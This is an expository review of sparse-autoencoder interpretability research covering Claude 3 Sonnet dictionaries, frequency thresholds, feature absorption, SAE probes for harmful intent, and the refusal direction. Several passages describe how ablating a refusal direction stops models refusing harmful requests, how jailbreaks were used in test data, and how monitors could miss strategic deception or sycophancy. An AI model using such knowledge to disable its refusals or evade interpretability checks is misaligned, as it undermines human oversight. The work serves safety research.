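A commercial language model comes with no list of what it represents, unlike the small networks, whose features the researchers had written themselves. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder and use its units as the list, but the model may still represent concepts that have no unit. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built such lists for Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They found good evidence that some units match concepts Claude uses, but also that a concept seldom had its own unit unless its name was common enough in text.

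### Units that behave like concepts

Templeton and colleagues collected activations from Claude's middle layer as it processed ordinary text, one for each token (a word or part of a word). They trained three SAEs on these activations, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the original activations.

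One feature in the largest dictionary fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the text fit that label for about 1,000 of the feature's activations, and the text fit well for all the strongest ones. The feature was also the most active one, on average, for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language they tried. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the dictionary was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

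A unit for errors in code passed harder tests. It fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it is not a general typo detector. It also fires on division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. Like the whale in the animal example, these are cases where two plausible labels predict different results. When the researchers held the unit at three times its maximum, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value, Claude gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. The researchers don't claim that the unit covers every coding error, and they suspect that many other units represent particular kinds of error.

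Another feature activates on functions that add numbers, including one that only calls another function to do the addition. When the researchers artificially activated this feature while Claude evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and said the function returns a sum.

Forcing a unit far above its normal range is a crude test of whether the model ordinarily uses it. Templeton and colleagues also switched units off one at a time while Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five units with the largest effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Lakers. When the sentence was about the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles units had little effect. The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts they found no such intermediate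 steps. Still, it shows units affecting an ordinary calculation in the expected way, which few interpretations of a large model had shown at the time.

The evidence is weaker when a unit is only slightly active. The Golden Gate unit also responds weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates by eye from a graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the unit's activations. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that the strongest activations matter most to behaviour.

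"Scaling Monosemanticity" mostly measured whether a concept is present when its feature fires. It reports difficulty measuring whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. This gap is more serious for safety work, because an evaluator who is reassured by an inactive feature is assuming that it would have fired if the concept were present.

### The frequency threshold

To find out which concepts had units, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a short phrase for each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five units most active on the phrase's last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each unit responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that said "especially Richard Feynman" would have barely counted, while "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have.

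They did this for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100–200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with one unambiguous name, then estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. The estimate is imperfect for words such as "lead", which usually doesn't mean the metal.

Common elements almost always had a unit, and elements that the text rarely mentioned did not. The relationship between a concept's frequency and its chance of having a unit was similar in all four categories, and larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a unit when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live units. A unit counts as live if it fires at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

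| Units in the dictionary | Dead units | Live units | One divided by live units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many units as the smallest, but so many of its units are dead that it represents concepts only about 12 times rarer. Extending the pattern, Templeton and colleagues estimate that representing a concept found once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live units.

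That is about 83 times as many live units as their largest dictionary had. The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of units multiplied by the amount of data, and they suggest that the data needed may grow in proportion to the number of units. If so, and if the share of dead units stayed the same, training the billion-unit dictionary would take about 83 × 83, or 7,000, times as much computation. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Claude. They expect that finding all of them, in every layer, with current methods would take much more computation than training Claude.

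The test for dead units also can't reliably tell a dead unit from one that fires very rarely. A working unit that fires once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, so the test would almost certainly count it as dead. Some of the units counted as dead in the largest dictionary may therefore be working units for rare concepts.

### Why larger dictionaries reach rarer concepts

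Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, the observation that the *n*th most common item in a collection often occurs about 1/*n* times as often as the most common one. By this law, the millionth most common concept would be ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If an SAE assigns its units to concepts in order of frequency, a tenfold larger dictionary would therefore lower the threshold tenfold, as the measurements suggest. Zipf's law doesn't explain why the threshold is so close to one divided by the number of live units, since that depends on how common the most common concept is.

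The explanation also assumes that an SAE works down the list in order. An SAE's loss does favour common features, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a precise version of this. They assume that a model builds every activation by adding up a few directions from a fixed list of "atomic" features. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of the SAE's training inputs that contain feature *i*, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all features less common than the *m*th. Under some conditions on the data, an SAE with *m* units and close to the lowest possible error recovers every feature for which

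*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*)

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. In other words, the SAE recovers a feature that is common enough compared with all the features beyond the *m*th put together.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the *i*th feature's frequency falls as 1/*i*², the number of features certain to be recovered grows at least as fast as the square root of *m*, so a hundredfold larger dictionary guarantees ten times as many. If it falls as 1/*i*, as in Zipf's law, the rare features together are so common that the guarantee hardly grows. The theorem supports the order in which concepts appear, but it doesn't predict the threshold in Claude. In the researchers' simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

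Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-unit dictionary had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 units. Directions for more common features were more likely to persist. The researchers did not steer either model, so these results don't show which features the models use.

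Their results also show that a common concept can lose its unit through feature absorption. In a dictionary of 512 units, one unit fired on nearly all inputs beginning with "a", including 96% of those beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 units, the best unit for "a" fired on only 24% of the "ab" inputs, because another unit fired in its place. With 131,072 units, the best unit again fired on 95% of them. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more units per input, so the sparsity setting caused it rather than rarity.

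Similarly, one San Francisco unit in Claude's smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Peng and colleagues think that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too high and that these units mix a shared regional feature with more specific ones. They haven't tested this on Claude, but if they are right, the number of San Francisco units depends more on the SAE's settings than on how finely Claude divides the city.

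### The London boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But when Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary, they found units for only about 60% of the boroughs and found none for the other 13 or so.

Some boroughs may lack their own unit because a combination of broader units can identify them. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by a unit for "large non-capital city" together with one for "in New York state". The rebuilt activation can then contain the information even though no single unit does. This is difficult for an evaluator who watches single units, since each of the two would also fire on many other places.

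Claude's representation of the missing borough could also be in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, which was up to 35% of the variance. Salfati's results for GPT-2 suggest that even a much smaller remainder can matter a great deal. Claude might also represent the borough mainly in a layer that the researchers did not examine.

The counting method may also have missed some units. It considered only the five most active, so a borough's unit that ranked sixth would have counted as missing, as would one with a vague explanation. Strong activity is also a poor guide to importance. In the Kobe Bryant example, the Lakers unit ranked 70th by activity across the prompt and the California unit 97th, yet both were among the five that mattered most to the answer.

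### Frequency in Claude's training or in the dictionary's

Anthropic trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Claude's own training data. A word that was rare in one was also rare in the other, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell which frequency determined whether the dictionary had a feature for it. Claude may form a weaker or less distinct representation of a rare concept, as the experiment with features present in 10% of the data suggested for small networks. The gap in the dictionary would then reflect something about Claude. Alternatively, Claude may represent the concept clearly while the SAE uses its limited units for other concepts, in which case the gap is a product of the method.

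Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a preliminary experiment that changed only the SAE's training data and left Claude as it was. The researchers had searched the 34-million-unit dictionary for units about biological weapons and found few. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data. The new dictionary included a unit for modifying pathogens, for example to help a virus evade defences, and one for dispersing viral particles.

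Claude had not changed, so the difference must come from the SAE's data. An evaluator who searched the first dictionary for signs that Claude could represent pathogen modification would have found little and could have been falsely reassured. But the brief report of the experiment doesn't count the new units or describe any steering, and some of the units might partly track the style of the synthetic text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, similarly train SAEs on a narrow subject to capture rare concepts that ordinary SAEs miss.

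Peng and colleagues' theory also suggests that an SAE's training text affects what it finds, because the frequencies in their theorem are those of that text. When they trained SAEs for the same model on different collections of text, 26–59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Much of what an SAE finds therefore stays the same when the text changes, but in every comparison at least two-fifths of the directions had no match.

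This does not rule out an effect of the model's own training. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between how often a subject and answer co-occur and the success of linear edits. They used no SAE, so the correlation can't come from an SAE's training data. It was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). How often the two appear together in the model's training data seems to matter most, and a count of single names, like the one for Claude, does not measure that.

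They also made the reverse inference, using how well a linear map worked for a fact to predict how often the answer appeared in the model's training data. They tested this on kinds of fact that they had left out when fitting the predictor, and about 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten. The quality of a linear reading is thus partly a measure of how common something was in the training data. Some errors were large, though. The predictor gave about 975,000 appearances for the constellation Boötes, which appeared 2,817 times.

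Constellations were also the clearest case of a model recalling facts that the linear map could not capture. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but edits with the map succeeded only 44% of the time. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times in the training set. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts. Exceptions like this one should concern evaluators looking for rare knowledge.

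Both explanations therefore have some support, and they are compatible. Claude's training may affect whether a concept gets a simple direction of its own, while the SAE's training affects which of those directions get units. Researchers could extend Anthropic's experiment to separate the two effects. They would change the SAE's training data by adding text about elements that were rare in Claude's training and removing text about elements that were common, then check which elements gained or lost units. If the units followed the new frequencies exactly, Claude's training would have no separate effect on the threshold.

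### Common words, rare words and their neighbours

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied the effect of frequency in a network whose features they knew. They took 10,000 common words, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text. A small network had to compress this list of 10,000 zeros and ones into 800 numbers and then rebuild it. The network is an autoencoder like an SAE, but it compresses its input instead of spreading it out, and it stands in here for the model under study. Its rebuilt value for word *i* is

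*x̂*ᵢ = ReLU(‖*w*ᵢ‖²*x*ᵢ + Σ(*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the word is present, *w*ᵢ is its direction in the 800-dimensional space, *b*ᵢ is an offset, and the sum runs over all the other words. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is what the other words in the passage contribute.

With one version of this network, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, using an *R*² of 0.5 as the threshold. Another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder. Presumably, neither decoder reached the threshold for the other 5,405 words.

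The figure of 4,073 is limited evidence about SAE units and linear probes, which might still detect many of these words. The network's own decoder differs from a linear one only in its cut-off at zero. An SAE unit has the same cut-off, and a linear probe used as a classifier has a similar one. The result gives clearer reason for caution about measures based on linear regression, such as variance explained.

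When the input contained only the rarer word "Beatles", the network rebuilt almost nothing. In real passages it rebuilt the word fairly well, with an *R*² above 0.5, because related words such as the band members' surnames added to its score. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". A successful reconstruction therefore depends largely on the words that usually appear near "Beatles", much as the probe for "mammal" was detecting fur, and it would fail if the word appeared in an unexpected context.

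Prieto and colleagues found that poorly represented words also ended up near words with related meanings. Even words with an *R*² below 0.3 formed clear clusters by subject. Templeton and colleagues found similar neighbourhoods in Claude, where units for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to the Golden Gate unit. Because poorly represented words can also cluster by meaning, such neighbourhoods are weak evidence that a model represents each concept accurately. However, the network in Prieto and colleagues' experiment only had to copy word lists, and a language model might benefit from keeping a rare word distinct.

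### How much a missing unit tells an evaluator

Claude could list all of the boroughs, but about 40% of them had no unit. If a concept that Claude lacks never has a unit, then a missing unit is roughly 2.5 times as likely when Claude lacks the concept as when it has it (100% against 40%). An evaluator who began with even odds should then be about 71% confident that Claude lacks the concept, which is far from enough to rule out a dangerous one.

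How strongly a missing unit suggests that Claude lacks a concept depends on how common the concept is in the SAE's training data. If 95% of equally common concepts have units, a missing unit is 20 times as likely when Claude lacks the concept as when Claude has it. If only 5% have units, the ratio is 1.05, so a missing unit is almost no evidence that Claude lacks the concept.

A concept's frequency helps much less in deciding what an existing unit means. In the animal example, 530 animals are mammals and 500 are furry, so a dictionary large enough to have a unit for one of these concepts would almost certainly be large enough to have a unit for the other.

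The threshold also comes from concepts with simple names, such as elements and vegetables, but many concepts that matter for safety have no such name. For example, there is no single word to search for to find the rule "deceive the user when nobody is checking". Text that discusses deception may be common even if text in which an AI system applies this rule is very rare. Nobody has measured whether the threshold holds for such rules.

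## Harmful intent and refusal: concepts that a dictionary missed

Harmful intent is another concept without a simple name, since a dangerous request can consist entirely of ordinary words. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs could detect it in prompts to a chat model. Their team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and expected them to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. Ordinary linear probes did better, and the gap was widest on the unfamiliar prompts.

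### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The model was the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, which anyone can download. For the training set, the researchers took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a set of requests that models should refuse, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They added jailbreaks, text designed to stop a model from refusing, to some of the harmful prompts. A prompt kept its "harmful" label even if the jailbreak worked. They also wrapped some alarming prompts in harmless tasks, such as counting the words, so that a classifier that only reacted to alarming words would make mistakes. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with other jailbreaks and other harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

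A linear probe can use any information in an activation, including accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few SAE units to rely on the concepts that matter, and therefore to work better on new prompts. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

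The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE unit could fit even the training set. Probes that combined about 20 units were adequate on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs were trained on ordinary web text formatted as user messages, which may have been part of the problem. Further training on real chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs entirely on chats did about as well. Adding the harmful and harmless prompts to the SAEs' training data made no significant difference. A shortage of relevant text therefore seems to explain only part of the failure.

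The researchers also trained full linear probes on the activations that the SAEs rebuilt. These probes scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A drop of 0.048 would lower the score from 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one about once in 20 comparisons instead of once in 1,000. Testing only familiar prompts would have suggested that the SAEs preserved nearly all the relevant information.

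### Was the SAE wrong, or the label?

Smith and colleagues suspect that a mixture of explanations applies. The SAEs may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. It may also be that harmful intent, as the dataset builders understood it, is not a simple combination of concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of units for it. If this second explanation is right, the researchers find it surprising that the linear probe worked so well on new prompts.

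A reader commenting on the post develops the second possibility, that the model might use a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", which agrees with the datasets' labels 98% of the time. An SAE unit for that concept would score worse than a linear probe on this test but represent the model's concept more accurately, as a "furry" unit would in the animal example. The reader suggests testing units against what the model does next, such as whether it refuses, instead of against human labels.

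Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a related objection in the same thread. Marks would not expect sparse probes to generalise much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable parts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he would have accepted SAEs coming a close second, but that a large gap suggests they failed to find the right concepts. He added that this experiment was only one of several disappointments.

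Another was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared probes on SAE units with ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The SAE probes did better on only 2.2% of the tasks. SAEs also gave no average advantage with small training sets, wrong labels or data in which as few as 5% of examples were positive.

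One of their units looked like an excellent detector for the phrase "living room", with a score of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the unit does not fire on the French phrase. Some units do work across languages, such as the Golden Gate Bridge unit in Claude, which worked in every language that Templeton and colleagues tried. But tests in English alone can't show whether a unit labelled "mentions of living rooms" responds to such mentions in other languages too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* similarly found that units that detect whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to new kinds of questions.

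### The refusal direction

Smith and colleagues did not intervene on the direction that the DeepMind probe found, so their results don't show that Gemma uses it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied a direction with better causal evidence, the "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models. This direction is the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones, and ablating it stops a model from refusing many harmful requests.

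Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Each had 32,768 units, the same settings and 400 million tokens of training data. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on real conversations with chatbots. The researchers then measured how well a small number of units from each SAE could reproduce the refusal direction. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 units to do better than a single unit from the chat SAE.

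The best chat unit fires at the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse. The closest unit in the web-text dictionary often fires on words like "bomb" and "terrorists", so the researchers read it as "referring to harm". On 100 harmful instructions, ablating the chat unit's direction was better at preventing refusals than ablating the web-text unit's direction, and slightly better than ablating the refusal direction.

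Kissane and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency, as with the rare elements missing from Claude's dictionaries. Web text often mentions harm but seldom contains a harmful instruction to an assistant. They also trained SAEs on the version of Qwen that had not yet been tuned for chat. The one trained on conversations came closer to the refusal direction than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text, so the training text mattered more than whether the model had been tuned for chat.

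The usual quality measures gave little sign that the web-text SAE lacked a clean unit for refusal. It explained 75% of the variance on chat data, compared with 81% for the chat SAE, a gap that would suggest only a slightly less accurate dictionary.

The experiment covered one small model, with one SAE for each dataset, so some of the difference could be chance. It is also less clear than it seemed in 2024 that refusal has a single direction for a dictionary to match. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several refusal-related directions that differ geometrically, although steering along any of them increased refusals in much the same way. A dictionary could therefore match one of these directions poorly and another well. The ablation result doesn't depend on refusal having only one direction.

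### Why a unit for "S" is silent on "short"

A dictionary can also have a suitable unit that fails to fire. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this failure, called *feature absorption*, using the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and looked for SAE units that tracked the answers.

One dictionary had a unit that seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe could read the S from the model's activation. A different unit, for the word "short", fired instead. The "short" unit's component along the probe's "starts with S" direction was about a fifth as large as the first unit's, but the "short" unit fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much "starts with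 S" to the activation.

Ablating the "short" unit greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer S. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the unit, ablating the rest had no significant effect. So the model did use "starts with S" for this word, but the dictionary represented it as part of the "short" unit.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Let *s* be the model's direction for "starts with S" and *t* its direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "sun" contains *s*, and the activation for "short" contains *s* + *t*. In a faithful dictionary, one unit has the direction *s*, another has *t*, and both fire on "short". But the SAE can change the second unit's direction to *s* + *t*, so that it reconstructs the whole activation for "short" while the first unit stays inactive.

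| Word and dictionary | "Starts with S" unit | "Short" unit | Sparsity penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun", either dictionary | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "short", faithful dictionary | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "short", with absorption | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training can reach this point gradually. Suppose the "short" unit takes over a share *δ* of the *s* direction, so that its own direction becomes *t* + *δs*, and the "starts with S" unit fires at only 1 − *δ* on "short". The rebuilt activation is still exact:

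(1 − *δ*)*s* + (*t* + *δs*) = *s* + *t*

If "short" makes up a share *p* of the inputs and other words starting with S a share *q*, the average penalty from the two units is

*p*(2 − *δ*) + *q*

which falls steadily as *δ* rises from 0 to 1. The error stays at zero throughout, so nothing pushes back. This calculation by Chanin and colleagues lets the combined direction grow longer than 1. If training fixes the length of every direction at 1, the "short" unit has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild the word alone. That is still cheaper than 2.

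Training similarly favours absorption in SAEs that limit the number of active units instead of penalising their size, because a unit saved on "short" can reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Absorption can occur even when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. In a simulation where this happened 5% of the time, the general unit fired at only 0.67 of its usual strength when both features were present.

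Absorption was worse in wider and sparser dictionaries. A wider dictionary is more likely to have a unit for harmful instructions, but it also has more specific units that could activate in place of that unit on some of those instructions.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, removed much of the incentive by training smaller parts of the SAE to rebuild activations on their own. Their SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 units in a fixed order. The first 2,048 had to rebuild each activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. Training minimised the sum of the five errors. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 units and "short" is not, the smallest dictionary can't use the "short" unit to represent the S in "short", so its error is larger unless its own units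 represent it.

At an average of 40 active units per token, the new SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 in first-letter tests, compared with 0.49 for a comparable standard SAE. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. The lower absorption rate is good evidence that absorption comes largely from the training objective and is not an unavoidable property of dictionaries.

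However, the nesting protects a general concept only if the concept gets one of the early units, which go to the features that reduce the error most across the training text. First letters easily qualify, but harmful intent might not, especially in a dictionary trained on web text. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't ensure that the same useful units appear in every training run. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, the newer ones were slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

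### A silent "harmful intent" unit

If a unit labelled "harmful intent" stays at zero, an evaluator cannot conclude that the model registered no harm. Suppose the model is writing an email that imitates a bank and asks for a password. A unit for phishing emails might fire instead, or the model's representation of harm might be spread over 20 units or be in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the DeepMind experiment, no single unit reliably separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, although the original activations separated them almost perfectly.

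Nobody has measured how often specific units absorb harmful intent. If they did so as often as with first letters in the standard SAE, the harmful-intent unit would miss 49 of every 100 harmful prompts. If an evaluator tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and it never fired on a harmless one, it would not fire on 149 prompts, about a third of them harmful.

Inspecting the unit beforehand would probably not reveal the problem, because people label units from the inputs on which they fire. Every word listed for a "starts with S" unit does start with S, but "short" is missing from the list. Rare concepts are likely to have no unit, while absorption affects cases common enough to have their own, so an evaluator would need to check both unusual and familiar kinds of harm.

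Average scores for label quality do not solve this either. These scores measure how well another AI system can predict a unit's activity from its label, and researchers usually give every unit equal weight. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting a frequency-weighted average, in which units that fire often count for more. Otherwise, an SAE could score well by having thousands of clear units for particular word pairs, even if a few obscure units account for most of the activity. The weighted average is a sensible measure of how understandable a dictionary is on ordinary text, but a misleading label on a unit that seldom fires would hardly change it.

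A linear probe avoids absorption, but the model may still comply with a prompt that the probe classifies as harmful. The DeepMind probe's near-perfect score suggests that the activations still represented jailbreak prompts as harmful even when the jailbreak succeeded.

### Unknown concepts and missing labels

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label. In the tests that SAEs lost, researchers named a concept in advance and then tried to detect it or steer the model towards it. SAEs did better when researchers used them to find an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

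In an early version of the DeepMind project's data, one of the best units for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to fire on question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

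But other methods can make the same kind of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE unit to find that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over a large body of text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. And although a unit can reveal a concept, the lack of one does not show that the concept is missing from the model, as with the London boroughs.

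Marks thinks a larger share of interpretability's value lies in cases where the evaluator knows which concept to look for but has no data that isolates it. His example is a model that might tell people what it thinks is correct or what *they* think is correct. If the two agree in all the available data, no labels from that data can train a probe to distinguish them, just as a dataset without whales can't separate "mammal" from "furry". A dictionary might still contain a separate unit for each.

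Marks and others had tried a simpler version with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed units that looked related to gender, without using gender labels, and the classifier relied on gender less. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so Marks regards the result as weaker support than it first seemed. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

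Labels can also be wrong. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, one of Kantamneni's SAE units matched the vote considerably more often than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels.

### DeepMind's change of course

After the harmful-intent experiment, the Google DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described a broader change in the team's work. The team had largely given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on related tasks with testable results. It would try simple methods first, such as prompting, linear probes and steering, and develop complicated ones only if those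 failed.

The team criticized its 2024 work on SAEs for judging them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. It says it learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but when the concept is already known, it recommends building a dataset that isolates it.

A commenter on the announcement objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. The team acknowledges a different risk, that a method can do well on a test task without solving the real problem. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. This detector could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

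## Feature dictionaries from random networks and repeated training runs

Besides lacking some concepts, a dictionary can contain misleading units. A unit with a clear meaning may reflect the text or the SAE's own training instead of anything the model has learned. Researchers have tested this by training SAEs on networks with random weights, and by retraining the same SAE from a different random start. In the larger models they tried, labels for units from random networks scored about as well as labels for units from trained networks. Repeated runs on one model often shared fewer than half their units.

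### Random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model. The first version was the model before training. In the second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, including the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding for every token in the text, so "dog" had a different embedding each time it appeared.

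To score a unit, a language model wrote a label for it from examples, then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the unit. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random versions about equally well. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

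A random network can produce meaningful-looking units because it still receives the same numbers every time a token appears. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of features, mostly zeros, and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by random weights *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

which has the same features in new directions, so an SAE can still find them. A real network also has nonlinear steps. In Heap and colleagues' small simulations, these steps preserved the structure and may even have strengthened it, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

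The units from random networks did differ in kind from those in the trained model. One unit from the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B fired on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis lessons, medical simulators and running shoes. A unit from another random version fired on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, by contrast, one unit fired on both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

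Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each unit's activity, −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token *t*. A unit that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. Average entropy rose through the layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random models. Some units in the trained model responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels, whereas units in the random models tended to have worse labels when they responded to more tokens.

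A unit can therefore get a good label score by tracking a single word. An evaluator could not tell from a "bomb" unit's high score whether the model had learned anything about bombs. The objection is much weaker for Claude's coding-error unit, which responds to more than one kind of mistake and affects Claude's output. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find only what a random network contains.

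### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained everything else. In another, they did the same with the encoder's directions. In a third, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.

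On standard tests, the SAEs with random parts came close to fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These SAEs are only partly random. The first two versions each train one half of the SAE normally. In the third, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so there was plenty of room for learning. The comparison shows that a large restriction on what an SAE can learn barely changes its scores on these tests, but not that trained SAEs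 are no better than chance.

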